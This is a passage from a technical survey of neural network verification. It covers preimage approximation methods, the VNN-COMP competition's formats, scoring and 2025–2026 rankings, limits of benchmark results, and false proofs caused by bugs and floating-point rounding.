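When the network has few inputs, PREMAP tries a split along each one and keeps the split that most increases a similar estimate. For images, it splits the neuron that divides the random points most evenly. It then adds β multipliers for these splits, as β-CROWN does.

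The table shows inner approximations. The target was to cover 90% of the preimage for VCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises on climbing and descending, and 75% for the rest.

| Network | Inputs that vary | Polytopes | Share covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS, average of nine networks | 3 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 4 | 66 | 75.5% | 30.6 s |
| Lunarlander (landing a spacecraft) | 8 | 97 | 75.1% | 76.2 s |
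| Dubinsrejoin (joining a lead aircraft) | 8 | 677 | 75.0% | 589.9 s |
| MNIST, all pixels ± 0.07 | 784 | 40 | 75.6% | 29.0 s |
| MNIST, all pixels ± 0.09 | 784 | 563 | 75.1% | 365.6 s |
| MNIST, central patch of 4 × 4 pixels | 16 | 678 | 42.7% | 514.3 s |

An exact method needed 131 polytopes and 6,363 seconds for the VCAS networks, which have only 21 hidden neurons each, and could not handle the larger controllers. The MNIST rows show that difficulty depends on more than the number of inputs. The patch has 16 pixels, but each can take any value from black to white, which makes many more neurons unstable than a small change to all 784 pixels does. The β multipliers matter most on the hard cases. Without them, PREMAP covered only 16.5% of the preimage at ± 0.09.

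Zhang and colleagues also compared PREMAP with the version of INVPROP in auto_LiRPA. For Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP's outer approximation was 1.23 times the size of the preimage after 9 seconds, while INVPROP's was still 1.88 times the size of the preimage after 6 minutes. For Cartpole, INVPROP's approximation was tighter, at 1.12 compared with PREMAP's 1.24, but it took 225 seconds and PREMAP took 6. This contradicts their conclusion that PREMAP is more precise on all the controllers. On a parking task with two inputs, INVPROP was both tighter and faster for outer approximations. The methods could probably be combined, since PREMAP mainly improves the splits and INVPROP the inner bounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

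PREMAP's coverage figures are estimates from random samples, so even an estimate of 100% does not prove robustness. On one MNIST problem, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes with an estimated coverage of 100% of the box. The samples could still have missed a small gap containing a counterexample. PREMAP also took 5.6 seconds to report that VCAS gives the correct advisory on at least 90% of the inputs in one scenario, but this is not a proof either, because the published algorithm compares estimated volumes.

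### Many dimensions

A box in d dimensions takes 2d half-spaces, so 1,568 are enough for a box over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Forty evenly spaced half-spaces fit a disc to within 0.2%, but the number needed to fit a ball closely grows exponentially with the dimension. In six dimensions, the smallest box around a ball has 12 times the ball's volume. Kotha and colleagues expect that in higher dimensions INVPROP will work best with boxes and struggle with shapes like spheres.

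Small errors also multiply across dimensions. A box that is 5% too wide in each of 784 dimensions has about 4 × 10¹⁶ times the correct volume. Such a box can still help tighten a verifier's bounds, but it is almost useless for estimating what share of the inputs is unsafe.

If the preimage has several separate parts, a single convex approximation also includes everything between them. Input splits can separate the parts, but Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues report in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) that these splits scale poorly beyond a few dimensions, so their program, PREMAP2, mainly splits neurons. After each split, it works out what the new constraint implies for earlier layers and the input, much as *Clip-and-Verify* does, and it draws new random points when a piece has too few left. They report that PREMAP2 runs at least ten times faster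 than PREMAP on control tasks and finishes three times as many of the non-trivial patch problems within the time limit. It also adds confidence intervals for the volumes and handles convolutional networks, though those tested were small, with three convolutional layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels.

### Giving up the guarantee

Marzari and colleagues argue that sound methods will keep running into the #P-hardness of the problem, and accept a small error instead. Their program, RF-ProVe, labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them and trains decision trees on the results. Each tree cuts the input region into boxes. The program keeps boxes that appear to lie entirely in the preimage and tests them with further random points. If less than a fraction R of a box belonged to the preimage, the chance that n random points all did would be below Rⁿ. Setting this chance to δ gives

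n = ln δ / ln R.

For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, a box has to pass 1,379 points.

On Dubinsrejoin, with a coverage target of 90%, PREMAP covered 78.7% with 1,002 polytopes in 656 seconds. RF-ProVe covered 90.1% with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, but about 0.3% of the volume in its boxes contained inputs that don't lead to the given output. That error may be acceptable for estimating how often a controller fails, but not for protecting against an attacker, who can search for those inputs.

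Approximate preimages can also help during training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds this kind of search into the training of networks that certify which states of a system are safe.

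## How VNN-COMP runs and scores the comparison

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has taken place every year since 2020. It runs all the tools on the same instances, on machines that cost the same to rent. Results from different papers are hard to combine because authors who introduce a verifier usually choose the networks, machines and time limits themselves. The comparison between α,β-CROWN and DeepSRGR, which ran without a GPU, had this problem.

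### From the call to the final instances

The preparations take about five months. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set the deadlines for the latest edition: 1 May for the rules, 8 May for new benchmarks, 29 May for the vote on them and 30 June for the tools. The organisers then ran the tools and presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. Teams take part remotely and need not attend the presentation.

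According to the VNN-COMP website, a benchmark proposer supplies networks, properties and a program that generates instances from a random seed. Some proposers come from industry, such as Collins Aerospace, which contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. Many other proposers also compete. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes 23 benchmarks, seven of which the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed. Both general chairs, Taylor Johnson and Stanley Bak, also belong to teams with tools in the ranking.

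In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain that teams must choose their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test sets. A random seed then determines the instances. In the Collins benchmark, it picks the sensor readings around which a tool must prove robustness, so a team can't tune its tool to particular readings. The seed doesn't affect the ACAS Xu benchmark, which always consists of the ten original properties on the same 45 networks.

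Teams may still use different settings for each benchmark. The NNV team, for example, chooses its starting method based on the size of the network and its input. The NeuralSAT team says its tool needs no such tuning.

Each team writes three scripts to install the tool, prepare an instance and run the tool on it, so the organisers can run everything automatically. The organisers publish the result files and the scoring program.

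### Regular and extended tracks

The tool teams vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. If it gets at least one vote but falls short of half, it enters the extended track, which has its own ranking. The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, and the extended track had 9 in 2025 and 6 in 2026.

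The benchmarks differ widely in subject and size. These seven were all in the regular track in 2026:

| Benchmark | What the networks do | Instances | Sum of time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 186 | 6.0 hours |
| CIFAR-100 | Sort small photographs into 100 classes | 200 | 5.6 hours |
| VGGNet16 | Classify large photographs | 18 | 6.0 hours |
| Collins RUL CNN | Predict the remaining life of aircraft components | 62 | 6.0 hours |
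| safeNLP | Classify sentences addressed to chatbots | 1,080 | 6.0 hours |
| cersyve | Certify that a controlled system stays safe | 12 | 0.3 hours |
| SAT ReLU | Evaluate random logical formulas | 100 | 2.8 hours |

The last benchmark turns 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof of NP-completeness. It uses generated formulas with known answers, so it can reveal bugs in the tools.

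### A file that describes a counterexample

All tools read the same two files for each instance. One contains the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that many machine learning programs can export, and the other contains the property in VNN-LIB, a text format developed for verifiers.

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample instead of the property itself. For the running example, with x₁ and x₂ renamed X_0 and X_1 and the output f renamed Y_0, the file in version 1.0 of the format is:

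```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1))
(assert (<= X_0 1))
(assert (>= X_1 -1))
(assert (<= X_1 1))
(assert (<= Y_0 0))
```

The first three lines name the inputs and the output, the next four define the input region, and the last defines the unsafe set. If a tool finds an input that meets all the conditions, it returns "sat" (satisfiable) and must supply that input. If it shows that no such input exists, it returns "unsat", which means the property is proved. Both terms, like VNN-LIB's notation, come from solvers for logical formulas.

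The last line is also the output constraint that INVPROP assumes, so a verifier can read it from the file without negating anything.

Input and output conditions can both combine "and" with "or", so a file can list alternatives, such as the nine incorrect digits for an image of a 7 or the separate boxes of an input region.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

Version 1.0 had no precise definition of its syntax and no standard program for reading it. Each team wrote its own, and the tools ended up accepting slightly different files. The format also couldn't express some properties that benchmark proposers needed, so they built parts of the property into the network:

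- LinearizeNN checks whether a controller for a taxiing aircraft stays close to a linear function of its inputs. This condition relates outputs to inputs, so the proposers added a shortcut that copies the inputs to the output layer.
- ml4acopf checks whether a network's plan for a power grid respects the laws of alternating current. These involve sines and cosines, which the format lacked, so the proposers added layers that compute how far the plan violates each law.

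Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the vnn-list mailing list on 14 December 2025. The new version has a formal grammar and strict types, and allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one property. A user can therefore compare two networks, or two uses of the same network, as global robustness requires. Parsers are available in C++, Python, Julia and OCaml, so the teams don't have to write their own.

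In the 2026 competition, every regular benchmark came in versions 1.0 and 2.0, while four of the six extended benchmarks came only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the new files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not support. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 next year.

### Machines and time limits

Each team picks one of three types of machine from Amazon's cloud service. The first has 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and no GPU. The second has 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The third has eight virtual processors and an older GPU with 16 gigabytes. The machines cost about the same, so a team that wants a GPU has to give up processors. In 2025, four of the seven ranked tools ran on the second type and three on the first. In 2026, ten ran on the second type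 and three on the first.

Proposers set a time limit for each instance in their benchmark, and these limits may total at most six hours. For ACAS Xu, this allows 116 seconds for each of the 186 instances. The organisers don't seem to enforce the six-hour limit strictly, since the 2026 time limits totalled 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 hours for ml4acopf.

Some tools take much longer to start than others, so the organisers time each tool on tiny networks and adjust its time limits accordingly. In 2025, the start-up time ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV. Without this adjustment, NNV would have lost most of the 20 seconds that safeNLP allows for each instance.

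A tool that used all the time allowed on every benchmark in 2026 would have run for 147.5 hours. These runs are expensive, so the organisers have published their evaluation platform to let teams test their tools on their own servers first.

### Points and penalties

A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. A timeout, a crash or the answer "unknown" scores 0. Guessing therefore raises a verifier's expected score only if the guess has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right.

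The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100. Suppose a benchmark has 100 instances. Tool A solves 80 and makes no mistakes, which gives it 800 points. Tool B solves 90 but gets another wrong, which gives it 900 − 150 = 750 points. A scores 100 and B scores 93.75, although B solved ten more instances. With a second wrong answer, B would drop to 600 points and a score of 75.

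On the ACAS Xu benchmark in 2026, NeuralSAT and nnenum both solved 183 of the 186 instances. NeuralSAT scored 98.4, while nnenum, which had one wrong answer, scored 90.3. A wrong answer lowers the score more on a small benchmark. On cGAN, which has 21 instances, SobolBox got 19 right and two wrong, which left it with −110 points, counted as a score of 0. NNV solved only 11 instances but had no wrong answers and scored 55.

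A tool's final score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks in the track, so the maximum for the regular track was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026. All benchmarks have the same weight, however many instances they have. For a tool that solves everything, each of the 12 cersyve instances is worth 8.3 points of the final score, while each ACAS Xu instance is worth about half a point. A tool can score 100 on a benchmark without solving every instance. In 2026, α,β-CROWN got 100 on a benchmark of hard image classifiers by solving 38 of 60 instances, because no other tool solved more than 33.

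Tools have earned no extra points for speed since 2024. A tool that needs one second gets the same 10 points as one that finishes just before the time limit.

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one claiming a counterexample must produce it. The organisers run the network on the counterexample with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for ONNX networks. If the output is unsafe, the tools that claimed a proof were wrong. In 2025, there was a dispute over how exactly the output must violate the property, because rounding errors differ between machines.

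### The 2025 ranking

Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew while the organisers were running the tools. The table shows the regular track.

| Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1,493 | 1,082 | Bound propagation, branch and bound, cuts |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,382 | 1,055 | Bound propagation in a search that learns from contradictions |
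| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,074 | 1,018 | Zonotopes, with splits of inputs or neurons |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 926 | 946 | Zonotopes on a GPU, with both kinds of split |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 747 | 354 | Star sets, first approximate and then exact |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 810 | 786 | Star sets, combined with coarser approximations |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 1,122 | 317 | Sampling and numerical optimisation |

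α,β-CROWN averaged 98 out of 100 per benchmark. Its lead over NeuralSAT was 138 instances, of which 111 were proofs.

NeuralSAT uses a search method from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it records a rule that excludes this combination from the rest of the search. The cuts in BICCOS serve a similar purpose.

Zonotopes and star sets both describe the set of values that a layer's neurons can take together. A zonotope consists of a central point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1. Different neurons can share weights, so a zonotope captures dependencies that intervals lose. In the running example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ can serve as the weights, and the zonotope for z₁ and z₂ then preserves the relation z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁. A star set adds linear inequalities between the weights, which makes it more precise,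 but finding a neuron's range then usually requires solving a linear program.

CORA also uses the refinement method by Koller and colleagues, which repeatedly shrinks the input region while keeping all the unsafe inputs inside it.

The number of proofs overstates what SobolBox can do. It samples inputs, searches from there for the network's largest and smallest outputs, and returns "unsat" if the range it finds contains no unsafe output. It can miss a narrow peak between the samples, and its developer calls these answers unsound. SobolBox had 55 wrong answers, far more than any other tool. NNV also has a mode for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

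NNV finished ahead of nnenum and SobolBox, although both of those tools solved more instances. This is partly because NNV took part in 15 of the 16 benchmarks, while nnenum took part in 11 and SobolBox in nine. Kaulen and colleagues also published a second ranking that allows for small rounding errors when checking counterexamples. In that ranking, nnenum finishes ahead of NNV, and α,β-CROWN gets the full 1,600 points.

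### The 2026 ranking

In 2026, eleven teams submitted 13 tools, and the regular track grew to 3,373 instances.

| Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | new |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 2 |
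| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 5 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 4 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | new |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | new |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | new |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | new |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 6 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 | 7 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 | new |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and won again. It also got the full 600 points in the extended track, where Vibecheck came second with 574 and PyRAT third with 478.

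In the regular track, Vibecheck solved only 56 fewer instances than the winner and received no penalties. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines methods that other tools already used: bound propagation with optimised slopes, zonotopes, star sets, a MIP solver, and branch and bound on a GPU.

NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth. It produced more proofs than PyRAT but also had 94 wrong answers, while PyRAT had none. Agate, an early version of a new tool, lost all its points because a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

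Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and leaves the problem unsolved if all three fail. It never splits a problem into smaller ones, as branch and bound does. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the difference in proofs probably comes from branch and bound, although SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a GPU.

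### How the field converged

VNN-COMP grew out of a 2019 workshop and first took place in 2020. The organisers introduced standard file formats and hardware in 2021, and a standard counterexample format and fully automatic evaluation in 2022. α,β-CROWN won each of the last three editions, adding GenBaB and BICCOS in 2024 and *Clip-and-Verify* in 2025. Its team does not list INVPROP among the methods in these entries. The rankings below it have changed more. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that PyRAT came second and Marabou, a solver that Guy Katz and Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team help to develop, came third. Both ran without a GPU. NeuralSAT came last of eight that year, so LeCates and Wu's description of it as one of the top two tools in the last two competitions fits only 2025, at least by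 the main rankings. CORA rose from seventh to fourth in 2025 after its team added simultaneous splits of inputs and neurons. PyRAT switched to a GPU machine in 2026, when the top eight tools all ran on one. Kaulen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the best tools seemed to be converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs, and Ladner and colleagues found the same a year later. PyRAT's third place with zonotopes suggests that the exact form of the bounds matters less than computing them for many subproblems at once.

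## What the benchmark results can and cannot show

α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the regular instances in 2025, but that doesn't mean it has a 95% chance of solving a new problem. The people who proposed the benchmarks chose the networks, the input regions and the time limits, and some of them removed instances that were too easy. The percentage reflects these choices as well as the tool's strength.

### Instances removed in advance

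The CIFAR-100 benchmark has two image classifiers and 100 random test images for each. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, and Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the team's description of it. The team removed every image for which plain CROWN could already prove robustness. It kept some images with counterexamples, about 18% of the set, to help catch tools that report false properties as proved. The team filtered TinyImageNet, which also has 200 images, in a similar way.

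The ViT benchmark has two small Transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images. The team removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those for which a gradient attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 remaining instances, or 62.5%. This is its success rate on the images that were left, not the share of all test images on which the networks are robust. One can't calculate that share without knowing how many images the team removed.

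On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 100 of the 200 instances and found counterexamples for 29. About 36 instances have counterexamples, so a sound tool could prove at most about 164. α,β-CROWN proved about 61% of that maximum.

When Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on an object detection network, they reported how many easy instances they left out, which gives an idea of how much filtering matters.

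| Instances | Proved without INVPROP | Proved with INVPROP |
|---|---|---|
| All 464 | 396 (85%) | 402 (87%) |
| The 116 left after filtering | 48 (41%) | 54 (47%) |

INVPROP adds the same six proofs in both rows, a gain of 1.3 percentage points on the full set and 5.2 on the filtered one. Under the competition's scoring, the version without INVPROP would get 98.5 points on the full set and 88.9 on the filtered set. Filtering makes sense in a competition because easy instances make good tools harder to tell apart, but a user who wants to know how many of their own images a tool can handle needs the unfiltered figure.

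The filter may not favour the CROWN family, because it removes instances that any tool built on CROWN would certainly solve and that other tools might miss. However, the CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN bounds, which probably makes them easier to verify for tools that use the same bounds.

### Benchmarks proposed by competitors

The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed at least seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025, including four of the 16 in the regular track. Most of its lead over second-placed NeuralSAT comes from those four.

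| Regular benchmarks, 2025 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 67.9 | 27.4 | 40.5 |
| NN4Sys (networks inside databases and video streaming) | 100.0 | 61.9 | 38.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 100.0 | 78.9 | 21.1 |
| SoundnessBench (hidden counterexamples) | 100.0 | 84.0 | 16.0 |
| The other 12 together | 1,199.0 | 1,178.0 | 21.0 |

The four benchmarks account for 85% of α,β-CROWN's lead over NeuralSAT. Without them, the top four tools would finish in the same order, but these two would have almost equal scores.

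This doesn't prove that the team chose benchmarks to suit its tool. The two tools tied on eight of the other 12 benchmarks. On seven of those, both solved everything, so neither could hardly have taken a lead. The team may have proposed harder problems. Researchers also naturally propose the kinds of network they have been working on, which their tool will then support well. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Other teams gained less from their own proposals. CORA came fourth on the benchmark its team proposed, and nnenum came fifth on cGAN, a set of image generators that nnenum's developers helped to propose.

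The CIFAR-100 scores also include points for contradictory answers. NNV claimed proofs on 190 of the 200 instances and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples on 29, so they contradicted each other on at least 19, and the organisers penalised neither. As a result, NNV came first and α,β-CROWN got only 67.9 points. In the organisers' second ranking, which tolerates rounding errors of up to one in a million, NNV gets 19 penalties and drops to last place on this benchmark, while α,β-CROWN gets 100 points. α,β-CROWN's overall lead over NeuralSAT is also larger in that ranking, and the α,β-CROWN team's own four benchmarks account for 91% of that lead.

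### Tuning for known networks

A random seed picks the final instances, so teams cannot tune their tools to particular images. They can still tune them to particular networks, which they know in advance. For example, the PyRAT team selects among several verification modes, and the α,β-CROWN team uses an exact MIP formulation for some smaller networks.

Kaulen and colleagues give no reason for allowing such tuning. One argument for it is that tuned results show what a method can achieve when experts configure it, and a company that has to certify a single network might also spend weeks on the settings. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, call this the perspective of a tool developer and contrast it with that of a practitioner, who typically uses a tool with its default settings. Most verifiers have dozens of settings,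 and choosing good ones takes expertise and computing time that practitioners may not have.

The organisers also seem to see tuning as a problem. In their report on the 2025 competition, they list reducing it among their ideas for future editions, along with scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. At present, a score can rise from the previous year because of better methods, better settings, easier benchmarks or weaker rivals.

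### Ranking programs and measuring techniques

A competition entry's score depends on the whole program, including the attack that looks for counterexamples, the bounds, the splitting rule, the cuts, the use of the GPU and the code that reads the files. To measure the effect of one technique, researchers have to run an ablation, which compares the same program with and without that technique on the same instances and the same machine.

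The α,β-CROWN team doesn't list INVPROP, which uses output constraints, in its 2025 entry, so the entry's first place that year isn't evidence for INVPROP. The team reports that *Clip-and-Verify*, the new method in that entry, reduced both problem size and running time by over 50% when verifying controller stability, but this is the team's own figure, not a competition result.

The object detection benchmark doesn't answer the question either. In 2023 it was part of the competition but unscored, and Kotha and colleagues ran their comparison separately. In 2025 it was in the extended track, where α,β-CROWN solved 61 of the 72 instances (85%), the same percentage that Kotha and colleagues found for the full set without INVPROP. With INVPROP they proved six more of the 464 instances, or about one more in 72, so the competition was too small to detect the gain even if the team had switched INVPROP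 on.

The evidence for INVPROP in robustness verification comes from ablations by Kotha and colleagues, who measured its gains over the 2023 version of α,β-CROWN. Since *Clip-and-Verify* uses some of the same information about where counterexamples can be, INVPROP might add less to the current version of α,β-CROWN.

### Eight verifiers at default settings

König and colleagues tested eight complete verifiers as a practitioner would use them, at their default settings. They collected 79 image classifiers from earlier publications, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and checked whether each classifier was robust around each of 100 images. They first allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.012, then repeated the tests with eight other limits between 0.004 and 0.04. Each run was limited to one hour. The five CPU tools could use one processor core and 3 gigabytes of memory, and the three GPU tools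 had a graphics card with 11 gigabytes. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

The table shows how many instances each tool decided, by a proof or a counterexample, on the ReLU networks without pooling layers at a limit of 0.012. Each dataset had 2,500 instances.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
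| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |

No tool was best on both datasets. β-CROWN led on MNIST and BaDNB led on CIFAR-10, although BaDNB solved only about half as many MNIST instances as β-CROWN. The ranking also depended on how much the pixels could change. Among the CPU tools, Marabou was far behind on MNIST when the allowed changes were small, but it matched or beat the others when the changes were large.

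Many of these differences have little to do with the quality of the bounds. BaDNB failed on the MNIST networks mostly because it didn't support their structure or stopped for other technical reasons. On CIFAR-10, β-CROWN and MN-BaB also returned hundreds of errors but few timeouts, and most of the errors had no stated cause. Neurify accepts only images stored with two or four dimensions, which ruled out many MNIST networks. An error is as useless to a practitioner as a timeout, but it doesn't show that one algorithm is weaker than another, and a developer may be able to fix it quickly.

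The CIFAR-10 column also mostly measures how well the tools find counterexamples, while the MNIST column mostly measures how well they find proofs. Of the 2,364 CIFAR-10 instances that at least one GPU tool solved, 2,262 had counterexamples and only 102 had proofs. On MNIST, 2,180 of the 2,308 solved instances had proofs. When König and colleagues counted only proofs, MN-BaB no longer added much on CIFAR-10, but BaDNB and β-CROWN still complemented each other.

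### The gain from combining tools

If tools solve different instances, a user can run several of them as a portfolio, trying them all on the same problem and stopping as soon as one finds an answer. To keep the comparison fair, König and colleagues gave two CPU tools half an hour each instead of giving one tool the full hour.

On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 instances, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone. These gains over the best single tool are small, at 1% and 5%, but users don't know in advance which tool will be best. For most of them, the main benefit of a portfolio is protection against a bad choice. Somebody who chose nnenum because it did well on MNIST, for example, would have solved only 76 CIFAR-10 instances.

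König and colleagues also reanalysed the results of the 2022 competition and found a different pattern. β-CROWN dominated the other GPU tools, and only VeriNet solved any instances that it missed, though only a few. They think the results most likely differ because the competition's robustness benchmarks had only 17 networks, while their own collection had 79 and was more varied. But the developers had also adapted their tools to the competition's benchmarks, whereas the tools ran on the 79 networks with default settings. Since both the networks and the settings changed, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

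The ranking is out of date. The study appeared in January 2024, before the α,β-CROWN team added several of its current methods, and it doesn't include PyRAT, NeuralSAT or CORA. The point about default settings and unfamiliar networks may well still hold, but nobody can tell from later competition results, because the teams tuned their tools for those competitions too.

### Making old instances harder

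Some of the competition's benchmarks no longer separate the best tools. On seven of the 16 regular benchmarks in 2025, at least three tools solved every instance. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, where NeuralSAT was developed, argue that many benchmarks are now too easy or too hard to be informative. Their program ReluSplitter makes existing instances harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones, without changing the function the network computes.

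A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always active, so it outputs z and needs no relaxation. But z can also be written as

z = 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z).

Two new neurons can therefore replace the old one, with the constant 2 going into the next layer's bias. Both new neurons receive values between −1 and 1, so both are unstable. With the slope α for the lower line, CROWN's lower bound on the same quantity is now

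1.5 + (α + ½)(z − 2).

At z = 2 the bound is 1.5 for every choice of α, although the true value is still 2. The network's outputs haven't changed, but the verifier has lost precision and may have to split two more neurons.

The ReluSplitter benchmark applies such changes to instances from ACAS Xu and three older image classifier benchmarks. It includes both the original and the rewritten instances, and the time limit is three times as long for the rewritten ones. It was in the extended track in 2025.

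| Tool | Solved, of 220 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 171 | 77.7% |
| PyRAT | 77 | 35.0% |
| nnenum | 24 | 10.9% |
| CORA | 6 | 2.7% |
| NNV | 4 | 1.8% |

On the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark that year, nnenum solved all 186 instances, PyRAT 185 and CORA 183. NeuralSAT has no score on this benchmark. The contrast is large, but it doesn't measure the effect of the rewriting, because the published scores don't separate original from rewritten instances. Most of the original benchmarks also used image classifiers, on which some of these tools are weaker.

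The construction proves, as no ranking can, that how hard a network is to verify depends on how its function is written down as well as on the function itself. Two networks that give identical outputs, and so have the same accuracy and robustness, can need very different amounts of work to verify.

### Choosing a verifier for a new network

The rankings are a good guide to which tool to try first on a network that has never been in a benchmark. In 2025, α,β-CROWN was first or joint first on 14 of the 16 regular benchmarks, most of which were proposed by people other than its developers. This consistency is a better reason to try it first than the total score, which depends heavily on a few benchmarks. However, it doesn't predict how many properties the tool will prove on the new network.

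Results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand, in number of inputs, activation functions, size of the input region and training method, are more useful than the overall ranking. Activation functions alone can reverse the order of two tools. In tests by König and colleagues, β-CROWN solved more MNIST instances than VeriNet on ReLU networks, but on tanh networks VeriNet solved 556 of 600 and β-CROWN solved 319. Proofs and counterexamples also need to be considered separately, because a tool can score well on a benchmark full of counterexamples without being able to prove much.

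Small differences in rank mean little for a new network. A missing operation or an unsuitable default setting can easily outweigh a difference of 21 points out of 1,200 between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on the benchmarks that the α,β-CROWN team didn't propose. A trial on a few dozen of the user's own instances will reveal such problems quickly. Including a tool that works differently, such as PyRAT with its zonotopes, is also useful because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share the auto_LiRPA library and may perform poorly on the same networks.

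## When a verifier's proof is wrong

The bounding methods behind α,β-CROWN are sound on paper, but programs built on sound methods still make mistakes. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. (The count includes invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs.)

Some false proofs come from bugs in the verifier. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proving every instance of the ViT benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues explain in *SoundnessBench* (2024) that this claim was unsound because of a fault in how Marabou used an external solver. The filter that made the ViT benchmark harder had also removed the instances most likely to expose a false proof.

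### Rounding in the verifier

Neural networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which have 24 binary digits of precision. Just below 16,777,216 (2²⁴), neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1 apart, and above it they are 2 apart. Subtracting 0.4 from 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again. Suppose a verifier has to compute the lower bound

(16,777,216 − 0.4) − 16,777,216 + 0.3.

The exact value is −0.1, which does not prove the property. Evaluating from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic gives 0.3, so the verifier declares the property proved.

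Numbers this large are rare in practice, but nearly every operation has some rounding error, and even a small error matters if the true bound is close to 0. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that attackers can exploit such errors systematically. Given a trained network, Jia and Rinard's method searches for inputs that refute a complete verifier's claim of robustness. They also constructed networks that make an incomplete verifier return wrong results.

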